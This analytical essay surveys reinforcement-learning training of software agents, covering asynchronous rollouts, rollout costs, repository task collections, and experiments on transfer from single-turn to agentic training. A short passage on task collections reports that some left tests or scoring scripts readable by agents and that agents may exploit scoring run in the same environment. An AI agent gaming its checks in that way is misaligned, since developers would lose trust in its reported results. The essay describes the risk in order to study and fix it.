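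Such failures were fairly common at scale. When Gao and colleagues trained a much larger model for Qoder, Alibaba's coding product, on more than 3,000 GPUs, 7 of 60 rounds had long failures while environments were starting. Training can also fail because it starts too many environments at once. Wolfe quotes a team whose training crashed Docker, the program running its containers (isolated copies of an environment), by launching 512 of them together.

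Even when nothing fails, some rollouts take much longer than others. Synchronous training can't update the model until every rollout in the batch has finished. Suppose seven attempts at the invoicing bug take 6 minutes each, and the eighth takes 30 because the model keeps breaking reminders.py. If each attempt has an equal share of the hardware, 70% of the hardware time is wasted. In the Qoder run, the longest response in each round was more than five times the average, and the largest number of turns was more than 40 times the average.

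Rollouts are also slow in single-turn training on hard maths, and buying more chips doesn't speed them up much. *DORA* (2026) attributes this to the wait for data from memory, which extra arithmetic capacity doesn't shorten. Dropping the long rollouts would save time but lose some of the most useful training signals.

Agents also need a different mix of hardware. Over dozens of turns, a model processes a lot of new text from its tools, which takes more arithmetic than generating text. Gao and colleagues compared two sets of GPUs of roughly equal cost. The set with more arithmetic capacity cut rollout time on a many-turn game by up to 47%, while the set with more memory bandwidth was 21–51% faster on maths problems with few turns. A cluster chosen for maths training may therefore be poorly suited to training agents.

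### Training without waiting

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by updating the model while slow rollouts are still running. For the invoicing bug, it might go like this:

1. The developer divides the GPUs into "actors", which generate rollouts, and "learners", which update the model. Both groups start with version 10 of the model.
2. The actors work on many tasks at once. When a rollout finishes, the verifier scores it, the result joins a queue and the actor starts another rollout.
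3. Once the queue holds enough rollouts, the learners use them to produce version 11. The slow attempt at the invoicing bug has only reached turn 22.
4. The actors switch to version 11. Some systems let the slow attempt finish under version 10 first, while others interrupt it and continue from turn 22 with the new version.
5. The attempt ends on turn 40, by which time the learners have reached version 13. They now have to learn from a rollout that version 13 did not write.

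AReaL, an early system of this kind, interrupts rollouts to switch to a new version of the model. It discards the model's stored calculations about the earlier text and repeats them with the new version (*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One rollout can therefore contain output from several versions of the model.

Old rollouts are a problem because they are a sample of what an earlier model did. Suppose version 10 ran the full test suite after its first edit 20% of the time, and version 13 does so 60% of the time. If we treat that step as a single token, version 10's rollouts contain it only a third as often as version 13's would. The usual correction multiplies the token's effect on the update by

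*w* = *p*(token under the newer model) / *p*(token under the model that wrote it)

which here is 0.6/0.2 = 3. A step whose probability has fallen from 20% to 2% gets a weight of 0.1. As the two versions grow further apart, some weights become very large, and a few tokens can dominate an update.

AReaL also uses a modified form of PPO, called decoupled PPO. Ordinary PPO uses the model that wrote the rollouts both to calculate this weight and to set the reference point for clipping. If the rollouts are old, clipping holds the model close to a version it has already improved on. Decoupled PPO still calculates the weight from the old version but clips against a recent one.

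Developers can also limit the age of the rollouts. ROLL Flash, a system presented in *Part II* (2025), caps the number of versions between the model that started a rollout and the model that learns from it. A higher cap reduces waiting but makes learning less reliable, and *ReFlow* (2026) found that the time saved soon levels off. Gao and colleagues tried caps from one version to six. The higher caps made each round at most 1.22 times as fast, and even a cap of two slowed the model's progress late in training, so they set the default at one.

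Even with a one-version cap, the GPUs that updated the model in the Qoder run sat idle for up to 62% of a round while they waited for enough rollouts. The longest round took an hour and a half. *Laminar* (2025) argues that one-version caps in general can't hide the time that the very longest rollouts take.

A cap can also bias what the model learns. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes between the age a rollout gains while the model writes it and the age it gains while waiting in the queue. Harder problems tend to need longer rollouts, so a system that discards the oldest rollouts may discard the hardest problems. For software agents, those could be the tasks the developer most wants the model to learn.

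Asynchronous training has roughly halved training time in some tests. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a twofold speed-up over synchronous training with a version in which the same GPUs alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model. Gao and colleagues' full system, which also matched tasks to hardware, was 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous one. But rollouts remain the slow part. In a SWE-bench experiment in *PEARL* (2026), they took 81.8% of the total time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates.

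Tasks are also getting longer, which offsets some of the gain. Prime Intellect, a company that provides training infrastructure and hosts environments, describes a test called FrontierSWE in which agents average 11 hours per task and fail nearly every task. A synchronous run that waited 11 hours for each of 100 updates would take about 46 days.

### What a rollout costs

Longer rollouts also cost more, and two estimates from 2025 differ on how much. In the Redwood Research post on environments, Greenblatt guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1, and that a company might make 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task. That comes to $10 to $1,000 per task.

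Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize estimated a higher figure from token counts. They put a typical SWE-bench Verified transcript at 20,000 tokens and a frontier training task, in their experience, at about 100,000. Because Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold a year, Erdil and colleagues expected training tasks to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 output, one rollout would cost $7.50 and a group of 64 attempts $480. Using the task five times, with 64 attempts each time, would cost $2,400.

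The table also applies their method to shorter rollouts. The last column uses the 12,000 tokens that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 needed for a competition maths problem, according to Oxford Martin AIGI.

| | Greenblatt's range | 500,000-token rollout | 100,000-token rollout | 12,000-token maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per rollout | $0.10–$1 | $7.50 | $1.50 | $0.18 |
| Rollouts per task | 100–1,000 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
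| Cost per task | $10–$1,000 | $2,400 | $480 | $58 |

The two estimates roughly agree on the number of rollouts, since 64 × 5 = 320 is within Greenblatt's range, but they differ on the price of each one. At $15 per million tokens, Greenblatt's $1 would buy only about 67,000 tokens, so he must have assumed shorter rollouts or cheaper tokens. Erdil and colleagues used the public price because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. This makes sense if customers would have bought that output, but otherwise the real cost is closer to the cost of running the hardware. They also charged the output price for the whole transcript, although much of it is text the agent reads.

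Their figure of 64 attempts looks too high for the example they gave. They attributed it to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero and had used 64 in the earlier *DeepSeekMath*. With 16 attempts, the cost per task falls from $2,400 to $600, which is within Greenblatt's range.

A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that his estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a company would want perhaps 100 updates with 100 rollouts each. This objection has little bearing on the cost of a single task, because those 10,000 rollouts are the total for a training run and would cover about 156 tasks at 64 attempts each.

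### How much an environment is worth

The cost of rollouts affects how carefully a company should build its environments. Suppose a $100 task has a 40% chance of giving reliable scores, and a more carefully built $1,000 task has a 90% chance. The company finds out which tasks were unreliable only after training on them.

If training on each task costs $2,400, a reliable task costs ($2,400 + $100)/0.4 = $6,250 by the cheap method and ($2,400 + $1,000)/0.9 = $3,778 by the careful one. If training costs only $32, which is 320 rollouts at Greenblatt's lowest price, the costs are $330 and $1,147. With these made-up success rates, the two methods cost the same when training costs $620 per task. Some published estimates of the training cost are above that and others below.

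Greenblatt agreed that, in general, a company could reasonably spend about as much on building an environment as on training with it. But he thought Erdil and colleagues had overstated what companies would spend on an average environment within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

Prices in early 2026 were between the two views. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, and several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but these were rare. Exclusive use cost four to five times as much. Some of the people who quoted these prices sell environments and benefit if buyers think the prices are normal, but a researcher at a newer AI company confirmed the range.

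Mechanize's staff now put more weight on quantity. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion, an engineer says that companies want very large numbers of cheaper environments for RL, and spend more per task on the tests they use to compare models. Erdil adds that a typical run uses each task only "a couple of times", because the model needs variety to learn skills that generalise. This is compatible with his earlier figure of five uses, which covered several runs. But the 2026 comments make the forecast of a few thousand dollars for an ordinary training task look less likely.

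### Where repository tasks come from

Repository tasks are much harder to supply than maths questions with known answers. Each one needs a project that installs and runs, plus a set of tests that the model can't see or change. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Patel and Kourabi observed that most public RL environments were still single-turn problems.

SWE-rebench makes repository tasks from changes that programmers have already made, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. It starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from about 30,000 repositories. A filter keeps accepted pull requests that describe the problem adequately and add or change tests. A language model then reads the project's files and writes installation instructions, and the system checks each task against the original fix, much as DeepSeek did for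 V3.2. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about 1 for every 21 pull requests.

Another way is to break working software. A system called SWE-smith installs a project and adds bugs to it. It can prompt a model to write a subtle error, change the code mechanically (e.g. by removing a loop), undo an old fix, or combine several bugs into a harder one. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. To create the invoicing bug, it could take a correct version of dates.py and replace "move to the next month" with "add 31 days". This method can produce many tasks from one repository, but bugs from real projects better reflect the mistakes programmers make.

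Both methods have grown quickly. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) extended the first method from Python to 20 languages and collected more than 32,000 tasks, but still describes the shortage of good tasks as a constraint on RL. Nebius' announcement of the release, *Meet SWE-rebench-V2*, mentions over 100,000 additional tasks. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) presents OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 tasks.

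In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a release of about 365,000 tasks that developers can run through a single interface. About 198,000 involve software engineering, and most of the rest involve web search. Prime Intellect gathered them from 23 existing collections, including OpenSWE, SWE-rebench V2 and a few benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Anyone can now download about eight times as many repository tasks as DeepSeek used for V3.2.

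The number of usable tasks is smaller. Prime Intellect tested some of the collections by running each task with the known fix, which should pass, and with no changes, which should fail:

| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks after checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

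Some tests depended on a network connection or gave different results each time, and some tasks passed without a fix. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect also dropped programming languages whose environments were broken. Not every collection has gone through these checks yet, so the total of 198,000 probably includes many more bad tasks.

The checks can't catch every fault. They miss tests that reject correct fixes, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, because the original fix always passes those tests. A model can also pass without doing the work. Two of the collections left their tests or scoring scripts where an agent could read them. Prime Intellect hides these until the agent has finished, but warns that an agent may still find something to exploit as long as scoring happens in the same environment. It plans to move scoring elsewhere.

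Large collections also go out of date as models improve. Erdil says that a year earlier, a company could take tasks and tests from public repositories and give the model precise instructions, but that such tasks are too easy for current models. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts have a 27% chance of all failing, so even a suitable task will often teach the model nothing.

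Companies therefore also pay people to build environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups that do this. Some combine a code editor with copies of workplace software such as Slack, so that a simulated colleague can change the request halfway through the task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of Slack at around $300,000. Founders said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grew. Prime Intellect has committed hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants to outside builders of open environments.

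### Why companies paid for the harder kind

Companies accept these costs because software agents are valuable. Kourabi and Patel say coding environments are in higher demand than any other kind, and believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code. Private repositories are worth more as training material because every competitor can use public ones, and models may have memorised the fixes in public repositories during pretraining.

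Environment budgets are large but still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If better environments can make even a tenth of such a budget more productive, spending $1 billion on them is easy to justify.

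Anthropic seems to have been especially willing to pay for environments. Kourabi and Patel say it was the first customer of dozens of environment companies and still focuses mainly on code while it expands into other areas. They think OpenAI spends more on data overall but spreads the money across more projects. Anthropic's spending on environments fits Claude's scores, which were stronger on repository tasks than on contests, but purchases in late 2025 can't explain how Claude had reached that level a year earlier.

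Coding products also help pay for training and can supply data for it. Alibaba's 3,000-GPU run was for Qoder, which it sells to programmers. Kourabi and Patel note that Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, can use customer data to train competitive models without the resources of a large AI company. A maths model has no comparable market, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for maths environments might already be shrinking.

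## Whether skills from single-turn training carry over to software agents

Neglecting agentic training did less harm if practice on maths problems and single patches also makes a model a better software agent.

There are good reasons to expect single-turn skills to carry over to agents. To repair the invoicing bug, an agent has to work out which file to suspect, see why adding 31 days skips February, write a correct replacement and notice when its own idea is wrong. A model can practise all of that in a single response. The agent also has to use tools and react to their output, but learning this might not take much training. Single-turn practice also takes less compute, since one repository rollout can use as many tokens as 100 single patches. On this view, single-turn training teaches the hard part, and a short agentic stage at the end is enough.

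A skill could carry over from one subject to another, from single answers to interactive work, or from one harness to another. Transfer of one kind is weak evidence for the others, and most experiments test only one.

### From one subject to another

In February 2025, Meta's *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skills learned from software training transfer to other domains. The researchers filtered the public history of 4.6 million GitHub repositories down to about 11 million pull requests, then selected bug fixes linked to an issue. Each prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files, including some that needed no change, because a model given only the changed files learns to edit every file it is given. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 819,000 single-patch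 rollouts.

They then tested the model on other kinds of tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of Llama on synthetic examples built from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Test | Llama before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
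| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Maths, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Maths, lenient answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues claim improvement in all five areas outside issue repair, but the scores for using libraries didn't change. The maths gain is 10.5 points under strict grading but only 2.8 when another common way of marking the answer is also accepted, so most of it came from following the format. The gain in predicting a program's output is large, but fine-tuning produced nearly the same gain. The results show that RL on a single software task left the model's other skills intact, while fine-tuning did not. They are weaker evidence that training on software improves a model's maths.

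The neglect argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from maths to software. DeepSeek-R1's results are discouraging, because it beat V3 by a large margin in maths but only a small one on SWE-bench Verified.

Training a model first in a different domain can harm later RL. Wang and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned a model on 3,553 examples of household tasks carried out through text commands, then trained it by RL on text-adventure games. They also tried the reverse. Training collapsed quickly in both cases, probably because the commands that work in one setting conflict with those of the other. But the fine-tuning involved copying demonstrations, which can fix narrow habits, so these results don't show that RL on maths would do the same damage.

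Transfer between closely related tasks looks better. In the household environment, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained one model to pick up objects and put them somewhere, and another on four other chores, such as heating and cooling things. On the pick-and-place task, the model trained on the other chores scored 82% and the specialist scored 63%. Transfer was weaker in software. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on bugs from one project raised its score across five projects from 4% to 11%, while the same amount of training spread over all five raised it to 22%. These experiments used only 90 training tasks and 25 test tasks, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

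### What a text-similarity reward can teach

SWE-RL never ran the patches that it scored in training. A patch in the wrong format received −1. Any other patch received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the one that the project's developers had accepted, as measured by a standard Python tool. If the tool compares the two patches character by character, the score is

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

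where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the number of characters in both patches together.

Suppose the real fix to dates.py is 300 characters long, and the model writes the same thing except for "month + 2" instead of "month + 1". This patch skips a month for every customer, but its similarity to the real fix is 2 × 299/600 = 0.997. Another attempt, also 300 characters long, fixes the bug by calling a calendar library. It shares only 120 characters with the real fix, so it scores 0.4. GRPO would then make the broken patch more likely and the working one less likely. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage solutions that are equivalent but look different.

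Still, by imitating real patches, a model can learn which of several files to change, how large a fix should be and how programmers in that project write code. The reward also gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a near miss. Because nothing has to run, a developer can use bug fixes from projects that no longer install, which avoids most of the losses that shrink collections of repository tasks.

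To measure the value of partial credit, Wei and colleagues trained another version that earned 1 only for reproducing the real patch exactly. They gave each model the right files and one attempt per issue:

| Model | Edits in the correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| RL, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| RL, similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

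The exact-match version almost never received a reward of 1, so it can have learned little except the format. Learning the format alone seems to have raised the score by 23.6 points. Rewarding similarity added another 5.8 points, which is a better estimate of how much the model learned about repairing software than the full gain of 29.4.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found that partial credit also helped agents working in repositories. When only a full pass earned a reward, RL raised the score from 4% to just 4.2%. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose to 22%. Replacing these tests with ones written by other models brought it to only 7–9%. Running the code gives a more reliable signal than comparing text, but a weak model may need credit for partial success before it can learn from either.

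SWE-RL scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 38.8% that GPT-4o achieved with Agentless. Wei and colleagues used a simplified version of Agentless in which the model found the relevant files, wrote 500 patches for each issue and wrote tests to choose between them. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. The model had practised only writing patches, yet it could also find files and write tests, so some skill carried over between single-turn tasks. However, it never worked as an agent. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a fixed sequence of steps prevents the model from learning through feedback, and they planned to add agentic RL.

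### From single patches to agents

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several universities, test this more directly in *Kimi-Dev*. They argue that single-turn training gives a model skills it can later use as an agent. They divided issue repair into two roles, one that fixes the bug and one that writes a test to reproduce it. Each role has to find the right file and then edit it.

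They began with Qwen2.5-72B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, including real code changes. They then fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about software issues. The model was already good at finding files after this, so they used RL only for editing. Unlike in SWE-RL, the rewards came from running the code. A fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed the project's tests, and a test earned 1 if it failed on the old code and passed after the real fix.

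To turn this model into an agent, the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,016 demonstrations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in repositories. They did no agentic RL.

| How Kimi-Dev worked | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps, 1 patch and 1 test | 48.0% |
| Fixed steps, choosing from 40 patches with 40 tests | 60.4% |
| Agent, 1 attempt | 48.6% |
| Fixed steps, at least 1 of 30 patches correct | 73.8% |
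| Agent, at least 1 of 10 attempts correct | 74.0% |

With one attempt each, the single-turn method and the agent did about equally well. The single-turn method's higher headline score, 60.4% against the agent's 48.6%, comes from choosing among 40 patches. The agent needed only 10 attempts to match the best possible choice from 30 single-turn patches, though each of its attempts probably used more compute.

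To find out which training had helped, Yang and colleagues repeated the last step from four starting points: the pretrained model, the model after the 150 billion tokens, the model after fine-tuning on reasoning, and the model after RL. They gave each one between zero and 5,016 demonstrations. With only 100 demonstrations, the model after RL matched the pretrained model's best result, which took all 5,016. This strongly supports the idea that a well-prepared model needs only a short agentic stage.

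However, most of the saving did not come from RL. After 200 demonstrations, the model trained only on the 150 billion tokens did about as well as the ones with more training. About 80 billion of those tokens were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction, including repeats, since Yang and colleagues used each example four times. Part of what looks like transfer from single-turn training may therefore be practice at agentic work. Without demonstrations, the model did worse after RL than before it, perhaps because RL had fitted it too closely to the single-turn format.

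Yang and colleagues also checked whether each agent's first fix was already correct, before it had rerun any tests. They made three attempts at each of the 500 issues:

| Starting point | Correct at the first fix | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 484 of 1,500 | 578 of 1,500 |
| After all the single-turn stages | 605 of 1,500 | 718 of 1,500 |

The extra training produced 140 more successes, 121 of them from better first fixes. In later turns, the pretrained model turned about 9% of its failed first fixes into successes, and the trained model 13%. Most of the improvement that carried over was therefore in writing patches, with a smaller improvement in what the agent did after seeing results, as one would expect from training that never showed the model any results. This split is approximate, because a language model decided where each first fix ended and the later gains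 include test-writing as well as self-correction.

Self-correction did matter for some issues. In one, objects in SymPy, a maths library, had gained an unwanted attribute because a parent class lacked a setting. In 40 attempts with fixed steps, Kimi-Dev never picked the right file. Working as an agent, it wrote a short script that showed its first fix had failed. It then printed the setting for every parent class and found the faulty one. The agents built from the three earlier starting points ran similar scripts but never found the right file.

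The benefit of a better starting point also shrank on less familiar work. Yang and colleagues tested the agents on newer issues and on issues in nine programming languages other than Python. The models with more single-turn training led when demonstrations were scarce, but with thousands of demonstrations the pretrained model came closer to catching up.

Single-patch practice seems to give an agent a partial head start. The two starting points in the table ended about 9 points apart, whereas agentic RL alone added 14.6 points to a smaller, newer model in *Agent Lightning v1.0*. If OpenAI trained o3 on single patches, which is consistent with the rumours about "software tasks", o3 probably already had some of the gain that people expected from agentic training. If OpenAI trained it only on maths and contests, it would have had less of that gain.

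### How much imitation to use before RL

Kimi-Dev's demonstrations came from a stronger agent, and a company at the frontier may not have one to copy. Wang and Ammanabrolu studied how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and RL. They used text-adventure games, in which a small model moves between rooms and handles objects, and assumed that a demonstration costs ten times as much as an RL attempt. They trained on small games and tested on both small and larger ones:

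| Demonstrations | RL attempts | Small games solved | Larger games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

The recommended training is 60 demonstrations followed by 400 RL attempts. A model trained only by RL needed 5,000 attempts to do about as well on the small games, and it still solved only 12% of the larger ones.

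The table clearly shows that a few dozen demonstrations are very useful. The evidence that RL is needed is weaker, because demonstrations alone did better on the small games and only 4 points worse on the larger ones. That 4-point difference could easily be noise, since the results for larger games also jump from 59% to 35% and back to 55%. The best mix of demonstrations and RL would also depend on how hard demonstrations are to get, and these games came with solutions.

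Wang and Ammanabrolu found that RL on repository tasks needs enough turns per attempt. With 10 tool calls per attempt, their 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing from RL and stayed at 3%. With 40 calls and longer responses, it rose from 4% to 22%. A short stage of agentic training may therefore achieve little if the attempts are too short, whatever the model learned beforehand.

### From one harness to another

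An agent also has to learn its tools. Companies train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use their own harnesses, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*. Some of the gain from agentic training could therefore come from familiarity with one harness, which wouldn't help much in another.

In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They trained one model in a simple harness called ZeroClaw and another in three harnesses, using the same tasks and combination of fine-tuning and RL.

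| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The model trained only in ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there, but just 3.3 and 4.6 in the two harnesses it had never used. Its relative gains were more even, at 42%, 29% and 38%. Much of the skill may therefore have carried over to the other two harnesses, where every model did badly. But training in Codex as well nearly doubled the Codex score, so the model still had a lot to learn about Codex after training in ZeroClaw alone.

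For software, the size of the gain also depends heavily on the harness. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO and measured gains on SWE-bench Verified of 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. Alibaba makes both the model and Qwen Code, so the model may already have been used to that harness and had less to learn. If so, a good part of the 22.6 points probably came from learning to operate Codex. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports more even gains for a stronger model, which improved by 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode. The model had started lowest in OpenCode, so its larger gain there also fits the idea that part of the training went into learning the tools.

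Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, but their results were less informative. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rollouts from four harnesses and tested it in those four and one other. They also tried calculating GRPO's advantage in two ways, either comparing each attempt only with others in the same harness or pooling attempts from all the harnesses. With pooling, a success in an easy harness could lower the advantage of a failure in a hard one.

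Gains averaged 0.48 and 0.77 points in the four training harnesses. In the new harness, they averaged −0.03 and +0.13 points, and none of these results was clearly different from zero. The choice of harness mattered far more, since average scores ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

This isn't good evidence that skills fail to transfer, because training produced hardly any gain that could transfer. The model solved very few issues, and it learned from a fixed set of 5,543 rollouts on 183 tasks instead of generating new ones as it improved. Le and colleagues refreshed the rollouts halfway through one run, but this made no measurable difference.

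### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A developer could settle much of this by making several copies of one pretrained model and giving each a different kind of RL:

| Copy | RL before the shared stages |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Maths problems |
| C | Single patches for a set of repository bugs |
| D | Agentic repair of the same bugs |

The developer would train every copy on the same few hundred demonstrations and then give it the same amount of agentic RL. After each stage, the developer would measure each copy's software score.

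The pretrained model should have seen no special agent-like data. Kimi-Dev was trained on 150 billion tokens of it, which makes it hard to tell what its single-turn stages contributed. The model should also get a little fine-tuning on the required formats before any RL, because otherwise the results could mostly reflect formatting, as they did for SWE-RL. Copies C and D should use the same hidden tests as their reward, so that they differ only in whether the model can interact with the repository.

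B, C and D should also get equal hardware time. C would then get many more attempts than D, perhaps 100 times as many, but a company has to make the same choice about how to use its hardware. A second comparison, with equal numbers of attempts, would show how much the model learns from each agentic rollout.

Every copy should get one attempt per issue and the same turn limit. The developer should test each copy in the harness used for training and in another that was not used to train any of them. The model has to be good enough to learn, which Le and colleagues' model may not have been. The developer should also repeat each run several times. A score near 50% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a single run could easily hide a real difference of 2 or 3 points.

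If C is ahead of A after the demonstrations but the two finish equal, single-turn practice only reduces the agentic training needed. If C finishes equal to D, companies lost little by starting with single patches, and the case for a jump is weaker. But if D finishes well ahead of both B and C, agentic practice teaches something that single-turn practice doesn't, and companies that neglected it still had a large gain to come.

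## How much agentic training raises scores on software tasks

The best public evidence of how much agentic training raises scores comes from open experiments, in which a team trains a model on repository tasks and publishes its scores from before and after. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, whose faults matter less when a team compares a model with its own earlier version.

### One recipe from start to finish

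Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the start. They trained it in four steps:

1. They chose the tasks. Of the 21,336 in SWE-rebench, they kept 7,249. They dropped tasks whose tests required names the agent would have had to guess, tasks with very large fixes or unclear descriptions, and tasks whose tests gave different results when run 50 times.
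2. They had the model imitate its own successes. It made 10 attempts at each task, and about 9% passed, which gave 6,548 successful rollouts. They fine-tuned the model on these, leaving out the turns with badly formatted commands. Its score rose to 20.5%.
3. They ran RL with a limit of 40 turns and 65,000 tokens per attempt, using 300 tasks at a time and 10 attempts per task. The score rose to 35.7%.
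4. They ran RL again with both limits doubled, to 80 turns and 131,000 tokens. They removed tasks that the model had never solved or now solved two-thirds of the time, which left 2,028. The score rose to 39.0%.

Both RL stages used a modified version of DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. DAPO makes four changes to GRPO, one of which is to discard groups of attempts that all get the same reward.

One change is to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. GRPO uses the same limit in both directions. If the limit is 20%, the update stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 10% once it reaches 12%. DAPO raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one the same. With the settings in step 3, the token could rise to 13%. The probability of unusual actions can therefore rise more in each update, so the model is less likely to settle too early on one approach.

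DAPO also gives every token in the batch equal weight, so longer rollouts have more influence. GRPO averages the loss within each rollout first, so a 100,000-token rollout has the same total weight as a 10,000-token one, and each of its tokens counts a tenth as much.

The last change is a penalty for length. The original DAPO penalises extra tokens, but Golubev and colleagues penalised extra turns. An attempt that takes *n* turns, where *n* is at least 10, gets

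reward = test result − (*n* − 10) / (*T* − 10)

where the test result is 1 or 0 and *T* is the maximum number of turns. In step 3, a successful 40-turn repair of the invoicing bug would get 1 − 30/30 = 0, the same as a quick failure. In step 4 it would get 1 − 30/70 = 0.57. Attempts became much longer in step 4, which Golubev and colleagues took as a sign of more complex reasoning on harder tasks. By their formula, though, the reward for a long success had also risen a lot.

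They also tested each version on newer SWE-rebench tasks that they had kept out of training:

| Version of the model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

RL accounted for 18.5 of the 27.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, and imitation accounted for the rest. The first RL stage clearly raised scores on all three tests. The second added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer tasks, where the standard errors are roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The final model also had twice as much context during testing, which could explain some of its lead.

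The original model solved 31.0% of issues at least once in ten attempts. After RL, it solved a larger share in a single attempt, so training did more than make its occasional successes routine.

A software upgrade disrupted Golubev and colleagues' training run. The new version excluded unlikely tokens when the model generated rollouts, but the training software still calculated updates as if nothing had been excluded. Scores improved at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training. They recovered once the team restored the old behaviour.

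### RL without imitation

*DeepSWE* (2025) describes a simpler recipe, in which Together AI, a cloud company, and a team called Agentica trained Qwen3-32B by RL alone to produce DeepSWE-Preview. They used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection made from past changes to software projects. Each of the 200 training steps used 64 tasks, with 8 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

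The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. Together AI's headline figure of 59% isn't comparable with the other scores here because it comes from making 16 attempts at each issue and using other models to help pick the best.

The run took six days on 64 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, which is 6% of what DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero. It produced about 102,000 rollouts, each taking more than 5 GPU-minutes. R1-Zero's single-answer rollouts averaged a little over one GPU-minute, even though R1-Zero is a far larger model.

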